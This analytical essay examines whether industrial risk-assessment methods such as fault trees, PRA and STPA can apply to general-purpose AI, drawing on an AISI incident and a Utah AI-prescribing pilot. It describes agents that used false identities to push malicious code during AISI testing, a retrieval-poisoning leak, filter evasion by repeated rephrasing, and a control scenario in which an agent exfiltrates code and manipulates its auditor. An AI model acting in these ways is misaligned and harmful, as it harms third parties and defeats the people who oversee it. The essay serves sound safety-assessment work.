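Suppose a model states a dangerous drug dose once in a million answers. In a hospital, a pharmacist checks each dose and misses one error in a hundred, so a dangerous dose reaches a patient once in 100 million answers. At home nobody checks, so the rate stays at one in a million. An assessor who assumed that the hospital rate also held at home would underestimate the risk there a hundredfold, and one who assumed that the home rate held in hospitals would overestimate it by the same factor.

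Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general models have so many applications that their risk is intractable to evaluate unless someone first defines the conditions in which a model should work properly. Khlaaf proposes defining those conditions.

The most harmful uses may be rare, like the agents in the earlier example of a billion daily conversations, so an assessor who studies only the most common uses could miss them.

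Capability tests do not measure how much harm a model will cause. Jackson and colleagues describe a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. A model that scores well on a hacking test does harm only if somebody uses it against a real target, and how much harm it does depends on how well the target is defended.

### Failures are random faults of separable parts with measurable rates

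Fault trees let an assessor estimate the probability of an event that nobody has observed. On the example platform, the assessor used the failure rates of one valve and two gas detectors to calculate how often isolation would fail, without waiting for enough fires to measure it directly.

This works well for hardware. Components fail at random, through radiation damage for example, and engineers can measure the average time between failures. Khlaaf contrasts this with software, whose failures are systematic, meaning that they result from design mistakes and continue until somebody changes the design. In Khlaaf's example, two processes in a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Replacing the computer would not help, because the new one would run the same program.

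Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems that cause harm. The claim of infeasibility is too strong, because Rushby's account of software implies that a systematic fault still causes failures at a definite rate while the pattern of use stays fixed. If one conversation in 100 million contains a phrase that makes a model give dangerous instructions, the failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per conversation.

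Systematic faults are also repeatable. Someone who discovers the phrase can use it in every conversation, so the failure rate for that person is close to 1. If the phrase becomes public, the old figure of 10⁻⁸ will be far too low.

The assumption that a system can be divided into separate parts also fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) contrasts AI models with a power grid. An assessor can divide the grid into parts such as generators, transformers and breakers, work out how they connect, and combine their failure rates. Modern AI models do not divide into mechanical subcomponents in this way, despite the efforts of researchers who study their inner workings. The paper therefore proposes a structured search for hazards, with risk estimates in broad bands.

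An assessor can still divide a scenario into steps, such as the stages of a cyberattack, but the model's chances of success at different steps are unlikely to be independent. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model that is good at creating malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Most current risk models nevertheless assume independence.

Suppose an attack has two steps, and the assessor estimates a 10 per cent chance that the model can do each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can do both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If one underlying ability determines both, so that the model can do both steps or neither, the chance is 10 per cent. When every step must succeed, wrongly assuming independence in this way makes the estimate too low, and the error grows with the number of steps.

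### The system stays the same between assessments

Past failure data can predict next year's accidents only if the platform stays much the same. Platforms corrode and crews change, but slowly enough that British operators normally need to review a safety case thoroughly only every five years.

AI developers train their models further and replace them with new releases, and the companies that use the models connect them to new tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks one aspect of this change by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they would grow about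 tenfold in a year and 100,000-fold over a five-year review period, although nobody can be confident that the trend will last that long.

The doubling time appears to be more reliable than the time horizons. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to account for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by 10 per cent, time horizons would still grow between 8-fold and 13-fold a year. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

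The growth in time horizons matters when a developer puts a new model into an existing product or relies on an assessment of an older model, because an existing model does not become more capable when a newer one is released. A tenfold increase in time horizon does not mean a tenfold increase in risk. An outdated assessment will probably underestimate deliberate misuse and the harm that agents can do, but it may overestimate ordinary errors, since a better model may make fewer of them. Developers therefore need to reassess their models more often, although Kinniment and colleagues also find that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

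### Nothing in the scenario adapts to the safeguards

An offshore assessor can give each safeguard a fixed probability of failure and multiply it by the frequency of leaks, because leaking gas does not adapt to gaps in detection. A safeguard that stops 99 leaks in 100 reduces the resulting accidents a hundredfold, and should do the same next year.

People who want to misuse a model can adapt to its safeguards. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of attempts to obtain dangerous instructions. If the attempts are independent, somebody who tries 100 differently worded requests has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. After 300 attempts the chance is 95 per cent. The filter therefore barely protects against a persistent attacker, who may then tell others what worked.

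Established industries have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. An offshore operator can therefore leave saboteurs out when it calculates accident risk. But a calculation for a general-purpose model would omit one of the main sources of concern if it left out malicious users.

Most current AI risk models represent attackers and defenders at a single point in time, with one likely method of attack and a fixed set of defences. According to Jackson and colleagues, both sides change their methods from month to month, and even during a single attack. Ignoring the attackers' adaptation makes the risk estimate too low, while ignoring the defenders' makes it too high. An assessor could model the interaction between them, but would then have to estimate many more uncertain quantities.

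The model may adapt too. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing a modern AI system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An agent with a difficult task may search for ways around an obstacle and find one that its designers did not anticipate. An assessor who assigned that obstacle a fixed failure rate would overestimate how much it protects.

### Harm begins only when the system enters service

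An offshore accident rate applies to a platform in operation. Reviewing the safety case before start-up is early enough to prevent the accidents the calculation covers, because the process equipment cannot leak gas yet.

Waiting until release to assess an AI model's risks may be too late. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI's investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

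A calculation that counted only public deployments would have put this risk at zero, because the models were not publicly available in the configurations that AISI tested. However, the failure rate of 10 runs in 122 cannot be applied to other settings, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

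The incident also shows what can happen when a system changes faster than its risk assessment. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

Ignoring the period before release always makes the risk estimate too low, but this assumption is the easiest of the six to correct. An assessor can add training, testing and internal use to the sum as separate classes, measuring exposure in agent-hours. Established industries already consider more than the accident rate covers. Feakins and colleagues explain that a safety case should run from the start of development to decommissioning, and they criticise AI safety cases for focusing on the decision to release a model.

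### Industrial hazard lists were never complete either

A defender of the industrial method could reply that critics who raise these objections demand more of AI developers than anyone has demanded of a reactor operator. No reactor or platform has had a perfect hazard list, and Garrick considered incompleteness the most important criticism of quantitative risk analysis. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A PRA limited to faults that start inside the plant would omit that sequence of events, however accurate its other figures were, but regulators continue to use PRA.

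The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this problem completeness uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines it as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) leaves out. Some of these gaps are known, as when an operator has not modelled earthquakes or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. Others are unknown because nobody has recognised that the failure can occur.

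For a known gap, the operator can either extend the PRA or use a bounding analysis to show that the missing item does not matter. Suppose the assessor of the example platform has not modelled collisions with ships, but records from similar platforms show that fatal collisions happen less than once in 100,000 years. Even if a collision killed all 200 people on board, this would add at most 10⁻⁵ × 200 = 0.002 expected deaths a year, or a risk of 10⁻⁵ for each worker, which is 1 per cent of the British limit. The assessor can bound this part of U because the missing hazard has been identified and its maximum frequency and maximum number of victims are known.

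Bounding analysis cannot deal with unknown gaps, as Drouin and colleagues acknowledge. They rely instead on measures such as safety margins, and recommend a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Some of these measures work even if nobody foresaw the cause of an accident. A containment building can hold back radioactive material whether the accident began with a stuck valve or an earthquake. The amount of radioactive material in a reactor also limits how much an accident can release.

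AI developers have some comparable protections. In the AISI incident, a human reviewer stopped the malicious code, although AISI had not anticipated behaviour that severe. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. The harm from an unforeseen use of a general-purpose model has no limit comparable to the contents of a reactor or the number of people on a platform.

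Experience also helps less with AI models than with reactors. Operators can run reactors of similar design for decades, and each surprise lets them add to the list of possible accidents for all of them. With AI models, new abilities and uses create new gaps in the list while experience closes old ones, and last year's incidents may be a poor guide to the risks of this year's model.

No industry has ever had a complete list, so general-purpose models differ only in degree on that point. A nuclear regulator has physical grounds for limiting U, even though Fukushima showed that safety margins can be too small. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such grounds for the model as a whole, which is a difference in kind. A single deployment with fixed tools, known users and few people at risk is much closer to the industrial case. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer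 in the estimate for risks that nobody has foreseen, but without a ceiling on U, an assessor cannot say how large the buffer needs to be.

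## Can the uses be bounded so that the industrial method applies?

Some safety engineers think assessors should evaluate each application of a general-purpose model separately instead of trying to calculate one risk figure for the model. An application here is a product or service that a company builds on the model for a stated purpose. Once the builder has fixed the purpose, the users and the tools, an assessor can list the hazards much as they would for an oil platform. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model could do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make bombs.

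### An operational design domain for AI

Developers of self-driving cars already work within an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. Its developer can make a safety case for motorways in clear weather alone, as long as the car stays within those conditions.

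Khlaaf extends the idea to AI in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. By the same reasoning, AI assessors can carry out one assessment for each intended use, describing each use under five headings, without first working out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task. The last column of the table gives one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer detector trained on too few images of darker skin.

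| Category | What it describes | Skin-cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone who builds, uses or supervises the system, or whose data it uses | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system where the hazard arises or spreads | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability or religion that may expose people to unfair harm | Race |
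| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect, such as data, money and equipment | Data |

The assessor chooses an application and a level of detail, such as the whole product or one component, then goes through every category and asks what hazards could arise from combinations of the entries. The assessor grades each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4, and for frequency, from A (frequent) to E. Khlaaf grades the skin-cancer hazard 2B, the second-worst grade on both scales. The builder then adds safeguards and the assessor regrades the hazards, and they repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains.

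Even for one application, Khlaaf's eight kinds of people, nineteen protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset give 1,064 combinations before the assessor considers any vectors. Checking them may reveal hazards that a team would otherwise overlook, but it cannot prove that the team has found every hazard.

An operational design domain helps an assessor list the scenarios for a quantitative risk assessment, but the assessor still has to find their frequencies elsewhere. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood out of scope, and the grade "occasional" covers probabilities from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹, a hundredfold range.

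### Can a model be safe on its own?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety have no answer until somebody specifies a context. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is in the web page or attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

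Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to many other failures. They also accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) goes further and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. Drawing on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and working rules, and distinguishes it from reliability. A facial recognition system that never makes a mistake can help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive updates and train for surprises.

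Dobbe also blames what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of materials limits what an engineer can build, but software has no such limit, so designers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should do. Dobbe regards general-purpose models as the extreme case and suggests that simpler systems would often be better where safety is critical.

In the earlier example of drug doses, the same model was a hundred times more dangerous at home than in a hospital, which supports the premise of both arguments. But a valve's safety also depends on the system around it, and its manufacturer can still measure how often it sticks, a figure the assessor needs for the fault tree. Dobbe accepts that engineers can analyse reliability at the level of the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that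 some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. A developer therefore cannot certify a model as safe for every use, but can supply part of the evidence for each application.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

A pilot in Utah shows how a narrow boundary can help. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health to let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

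The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and incorporates the company's proposal and safety protocol. The company may not use its exemption from the normal rules to offer any service outside that proposal, and all parties must sign any change. The company must have a plan for identified and potential risks, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

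With the purpose fixed, an assessor could begin a hazard list like this one, which is an illustration and not Nolla's own:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| The AI mistakes another disease for acne | The patient gets the wrong treatment, and the right one comes late | Refer doubtful cases to a doctor |
| The AI overlooks a recorded allergy | Allergic reaction | Software that blocks the prescription |
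| The patient does not mention a pregnancy | Exposure to a medicine unsuitable in pregnancy | Ask again before issuing the prescription |
| Somebody uses another person's identity | A medicine unsuitable for the person who takes it | Check identity documents |
| A software update introduces an error | The same mistake for many patients | Test updates and stop prescribing if errors rise |

The short list of medicines also limits how severe some of these harms can be. Isotretinoin, an oral acne drug, can cause severe birth defects, but the AI cannot prescribe it, however badly it malfunctions. The list limits harm from medicines even when nobody foresaw the error, just as the amount of radioactive material in a reactor limits how much an accident can release. The list does not limit the harm from missing a serious disease.

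The assessor can now draw an event tree. Suppose the AI makes an error that a physician could recognise from the record in one prescription in 200, and a physician who reviews the prescription misses one such error in 20. If each patient receives one prescription, the results for the three stages are:

- Patients 1 to 100: an error reaches one patient in 200 × 20 = 4,000, so the expected number is 0.025.
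- Patients 101 to 500: an error reaches one patient in 200, so the expected number is two. The physician should find 95 per cent of these errors, but only after the AI has issued the prescription.
- Later patients: an error still reaches one patient in 200. If the weekly sample covers a tenth of prescriptions, the physician finds only 9.5 per cent of the errors.

The risk to a patient from such errors rises twentyfold between the 100th and the 101st patient, even though the AI and the medicines stay the same, so each stage needs its own risk estimate. Physician review would not help at any stage with a pregnancy that the patient has not mentioned, because the physician sees the same incomplete record. The error rates are still guesses, and 500 patients are too few to measure rare harms.

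Bounding a use narrowly does not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about it in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

### Enforcing the boundary

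The most dependable limits are outside the model. If the software that sends prescriptions to pharmacies accepts only the listed medicines, a patient cannot talk the AI into prescribing anything else. Builders can also restrict an agent's tools, for example by letting it read a company's accounts but not make payments.

Identity checks limit who can use an application. To renew a prescription through Doctronic, patients must confirm that they are in Utah, choose a pharmacy in the state, and upload an identity document and a selfie, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). Tiered access also limits which of the model's abilities each user gets. A developer might offer full help with finding software flaws to security firms it has vetted, and a weaker version to everyone else.

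Usage policies are the weakest of these measures because a written rule cannot block misuse, so they depend on detection. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to make a model refuse them, since an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account rather than judge each one alone. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, developers had published little evidence of how well such monitoring worked.

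These limits protect an application, but people can reach the underlying model in other ways. A patient whom the acne service turns away can describe the same symptoms to a general chatbot, which cannot issue a prescription but can give bad advice. A developer that sells access through a programming interface may see the text without knowing what product it serves. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, identity checks or monitoring.

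Users can also change an application's purpose as they use it. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, discuss this problem in policing. A model that drafts an officer's emails can also summarise a witness statement or assess how urgently a vulnerable person needs help, and each new use requires only a prompt. They warn that tailored packaging can make a tool look narrow even though it retains the flaws and open-ended abilities of the underlying model.

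A small leak can matter more than everything inside the boundary. If a fraction *q* of uses falls outside it, the overall harm rate is

r = (1 − q)·r_in + q·r_out

where r_in and r_out are the rates inside and outside. Suppose the rate is 10⁻⁸ per conversation for approved uses and 10⁻⁵ for others. If 1 per cent of conversations stray outside the boundary, the overall rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, eleven times what the safety case reports. A builder who relies on a boundary therefore needs to measure how often people cross it.

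### What separate assessments miss

People who deliberately misuse a model, such as phishing gangs, will not commission safety cases for their use of it. The application assessments together would therefore leave out most deliberate misuse, even if every legitimate builder did the work perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners. But defenders need to know what attackers will soon be able to do, so Narayanan and Kapoor also propose testing models for early warning.

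Shared failures are also hard to detect when each application is assessed separately. Each builder could correctly estimate the chance that a faulty model update disables its own product. But adding up those estimates, as in the earlier example of 10,000 deployments, gives only the expected number of failures and does not show that every product would fail at once.

The model's developer is best placed to detect such problems, because it controls the updates and can compare records from different customers. Outside testers can also examine a model's abilities if they have access. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer outside testers, because a developer has little incentive to discover misuse that it cannot prevent. But outsiders rarely see usage records across many customers, and when people run downloaded weights, there may be nobody who has those records.

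Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York propose combining the two kinds of assessment in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". An ethical argument about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks sits at the top of their structure. Below it, a system argument covers the product in its setting, including what happens if it leaves its intended operating conditions. Further arguments about the models inside the product support the system argument.

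For each dangerous capability of a general-purpose model, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. Habli and colleagues compare dangerous capabilities to common-cause failures because they are a concern whatever the application. They would have developers show with high confidence that a model does not hide its behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, and would wait to assess safety risk until somebody has defined the setting.

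One of their examples shows why the setting matters even to the people who train a model. Researchers had trained an AI to recommend treatment for sepsis, including drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in the dose of these drugs can seriously harm a patient. The AI recommended large changes in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The figure fell to 8 per cent after the researchers retrained the AI with a penalty for sudden changes. They could do this because they knew the clinical hazard, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may never learn that a hospital uses it for sepsis.

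The BIG argument answers the objection about misuse and shared failures better than separate application cases do, but it organises evidence without giving a formula for combining a developer's figures with a builder's. Habli and colleagues say that arguments for the most advanced models are at an early stage and still need independent scrutiny, and call for case studies of real systems.

The labor required is another obstacle. If each assessment took one person four weeks, 10,000 applications would take more than 800 working years. Relins and Birks note that older, single-purpose AI was expensive to build, which kept the number of systems low enough for regulators to keep up. A workable scheme would have to reserve full assessments for the applications that could do serious harm.

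### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly separates a general-purpose model from the systems that companies build on it. The model's provider must give those companies documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, the tasks it is meant for, and its acceptable-use policy. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

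A company that builds a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, becomes its provider. The Act requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, both in the intended use and under foreseeable misuse. This is close to an assessment within an operational design domain. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it.

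The Act also covers users who change a system's purpose. If an employer starts using a general chatbot to screen job applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. This puts responsibility on the organisation that knows about the new use, although a regulator may struggle to find out that the use exists.

The evidence these companies share may still not be enough for a risk calculation. A description of a model's limitations does not have to include a failure rate for a particular application or an estimate of how often many applications would fail together. Providers of open-source models with freely available weights do not have to supply the documentation unless their models pose systemic risk. A company that builds on such a model may have to measure the model's failures itself.

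## Can a structured search stand in for a complete hazard list?

Separate assessments of each application leave out deliberate misuse and failures that many products share, so someone still has to look for hazards in the model as a whole. Nobody can list every hazard, but an assessor can work through a fixed set of questions chosen so that most serious hazards should come up in answer to at least one.

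Offshore teams already search this way in hazard and operability studies, going through a design pipe by pipe and applying guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of the process. Ziosi and colleagues write that general-purpose AI can strain such techniques, which engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems. AI companies have mostly searched less formally. Mylius (2025) reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method.

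### Taxonomies of AI risk

The simplest aid is a list of risks that others have already identified. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects them from many earlier classifications. These were hard to merge because some sorted risks by broad cause ("humans create dangerous AI by mistake") and others by specific hazard ("noisy training data"), so the repository has two classifications of its own, one by cause and one by the kind of hazard or harm.

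Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from Koessler and Schuett that taxonomies may give a misleading sense of completeness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and states that these categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The assessor also has to work out which risks in a general taxonomy apply to a particular model.

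### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework, PRA for AI, to guide that work. They choose breadth over depth, saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors start from four categories of "aspects" of the model and its surroundings. The numbers in the table are counts of the aspects in PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*.

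| Category | What it covers | Aspects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do | 32 | Deductive reasoning |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | 5 | Life and environmental sciences |
| Affordances | The access, tools and resources through which the model acts | 6 | Tool accessibility |
| Impact domains | The people, institutions and ecosystems that harm can reach | 18 | Societal infrastructure and institutions |

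For each aspect, the assessors imagine that it reaches the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms would become possible. They consider harms from the model's failures as well as its successes. For example, a model that plans very well could help someone attack a power grid, and a model with a poor grasp of cause and effect could give disastrous advice to the grid's operators.

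The taxonomy includes examples of specific hazards, but assessors must add their own. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest borrowing from established catalogues in other fields. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques, has an entry for phishing, which might prompt an assessor to consider AI-written emails tailored to one victim.

The assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. Suppose a company's AI assistant can add outside documents to its reference material. Working forwards from that ability, an assessor might see that a criminal could plant a document containing hidden instructions. Weeks later, the assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends the criminal confidential data. Working backwards from the leak, the assessor asks what could have caused it. This may lead to the same document, or to a route the forward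 search missed, such as an employee whose account gives the assistant too much access.

A list of 26 mechanisms helps assessors trace how a harm spreads through society. One of them, correlation, covers harm that emerges when many users or copies of a system make similar decisions. Tests of a single copy may not reveal this harm.

### Working through one entry

Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for the probability of a misuse scenario:

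P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the scenario is that criminals use a model to shut down a hospital network within the next year, and between 20 and 700 patients die. The assessors think there is a 0.5 chance that the model is capable of this. If it is, they think there is a 0.2 chance that criminals will use it this way, and if they do, a 0.03 chance that the number of deaths will fall in that range. The scenario's probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

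Evidence can inform each factor. For example, if testers got past the model's safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, the assessors could use that figure as partial evidence for the misuse step, after considering how closely the test resembled a real attack.

The assessors record a band instead of the exact figure, and a table converts the bands for likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is the upper part of the table, with severity measured in deaths:

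| Chance during the period | 1+ | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The hospital scenario has a risk level of 4. Assessors can also enter a worse version of the same attack. If misuse had a 0.0003 chance of causing 700 or more deaths, the overall probability would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the risk level would be 3.

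Each likelihood band in this part of the table covers a factor of ten. The severity bands are wider and get wider as the harm increases, from a factor of 20 for the first to more than 140 for the fifth. The framework also defines severity in other terms, such as financial damage, lost jobs and environmental harm.

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But even a band may be too precise. If each of the three factors in the hospital example could be from half to twice its estimate, the probability could be anywhere from about 0.0004 to 0.024. That range touches three likelihood bands and gives risk levels from 3 to 5. The bands also make the expected number of deaths imprecise, since a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of killing between 20 and 700 people means 0.02 to 7 expected deaths.

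The scale also has a gap at the bottom. The second-lowest likelihood band ends at 1 in 100 million and the lowest starts at 1 in a trillion, so a scenario with an estimated probability of 1 in a billion would fall in neither.

Team members first make their estimates independently. If the estimates differ widely, members compare their reasoning and may revise their estimates, and the team then adopts the highest one that remains. This guards against underestimating a scenario, but makes the result deliberately cautious rather than a best guess.

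### Reporting the highest risk instead of the total

An offshore assessor adds up the risks of the scenarios, whereas the PRA for AI report card shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects and the highest overall. Taking the maximum prevents an average from hiding one severe scenario. It also avoids counting a hazard twice, which a sum could do because the taxonomy's categories overlap by design.

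The disadvantage of reporting the maximum is that many moderate risks get the same score as one, so it cannot replace a total such as PLL. Suppose assessors find 100 independent scenarios like the hospital attack, each with a probability of 0.003. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26 per cent, and the expected number of deaths is 100 times that of a single scenario, but the report card still shows a 4. To see the difference, a reader would have to consult a separate grid that counts the scenarios in each combination of bands.

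The maximum also depends on how many scenarios the assessors examine. An extra scenario can raise it but never lower it, so a team that stops early tends to report a lower risk than one that continues. This gives a developer that assesses its own model a reason to stop early.

Wisakanto and colleagues report that expert reviewers liked that the method breaks scenarios into steps and works in both directions. A full assessment of a real model would be better evidence that the method works, but their paper does not include one. They planned to publish case studies.

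### Looking for unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from how people and machines control a system. An accident can happen even if every part works as designed, for example when someone gives a correct order too late. Analysts using STPA therefore look for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts.

The search has four steps. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which system states could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each process and what information comes back to the controller. For every control action in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

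Mylius applied this to a safety case that Korbak and colleagues had sketched in 2025. It concerns an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The main danger is that the agent sends secret code out of the company. Other AI models and a human auditor check its work, and a team of staff can shut it down. The third step of STPA asks four questions about each control action, here the shutdown:

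| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if nobody takes the action? | The team leaves the agent running during a leak |
| What if somebody takes it wrongly? | The team shuts the agent down when there is no leak |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The team shuts the agent down too late |
| What if it lasts too long or too short a time? | The team keeps the agent off after fixing the problem |

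For the late shutdown, Mylius describes staff who notice an attempted leak but let the agent finish an important project, believing that closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve harmful work. In a third, purely technical scenario, a bug stops the agent's memory from being cleared, and the company has no check that would reveal this.

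These causes are organisational, human and technical, and a team that tested only the model could miss the first two. The AISI incident also had a partly organisational cause, because AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access. STPA prompts analysts to look for such outdated beliefs among the people in charge.

Mylius concludes that unstructured methods may miss causes like the extra ones found with STPA, but did not have a second team brainstorm about the same system for comparison. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so the extra causes are weak evidence that STPA outperforms other methods. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The example covers one danger in a hypothetical company, a far narrower scope than everything a general-purpose model might do.

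Some evidence comes from outside AI safety. Google applied STPA to the reliability of its services, and Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. An earlier analysis would probably have prevented those incidents.

STPA does not produce probabilities. Mylius argues that expert judgement may suit advanced AI better than numbers, because data are sparse and some events have no precedent. An assessor who needs a number could take the scenarios from STPA and estimate their likelihood with PRA for AI.

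Language models could make this work cheaper. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them to help engineers draft unsafe control actions and their causes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA, but notes that an AI tool for safety analysis can itself affect safety. It therefore applies STPA to its own tool.

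### When to stop searching

PRA for AI has no fixed rule for when assessors have searched enough. Wisakanto and colleagues say that the right amount of searching depends on the aspect, the context and the available information, and they ask assessors to record their reasons for moving on. A regulator can read those reasons but has no standard to check them against.

The search can also become unmanageable. The taxonomy has 61 aspects, which form 1,830 pairs. At an hour per pair, one person would need about a year to check how each pair might interact. There are 35,990 possible groups of three, and Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using known threats and new ideas to choose which to examine, rather than going through them all. STPA also grows quickly, since a diagram with 30 control actions produces 120 questions and each unsafe action may have several causes.

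A structure can even narrow the search. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* acknowledges that its categories and examples may anchor assessors' thinking and keep them from considering unusual scenarios. Khlaaf likewise advises against relying on hazard analysis alone to explore risk.

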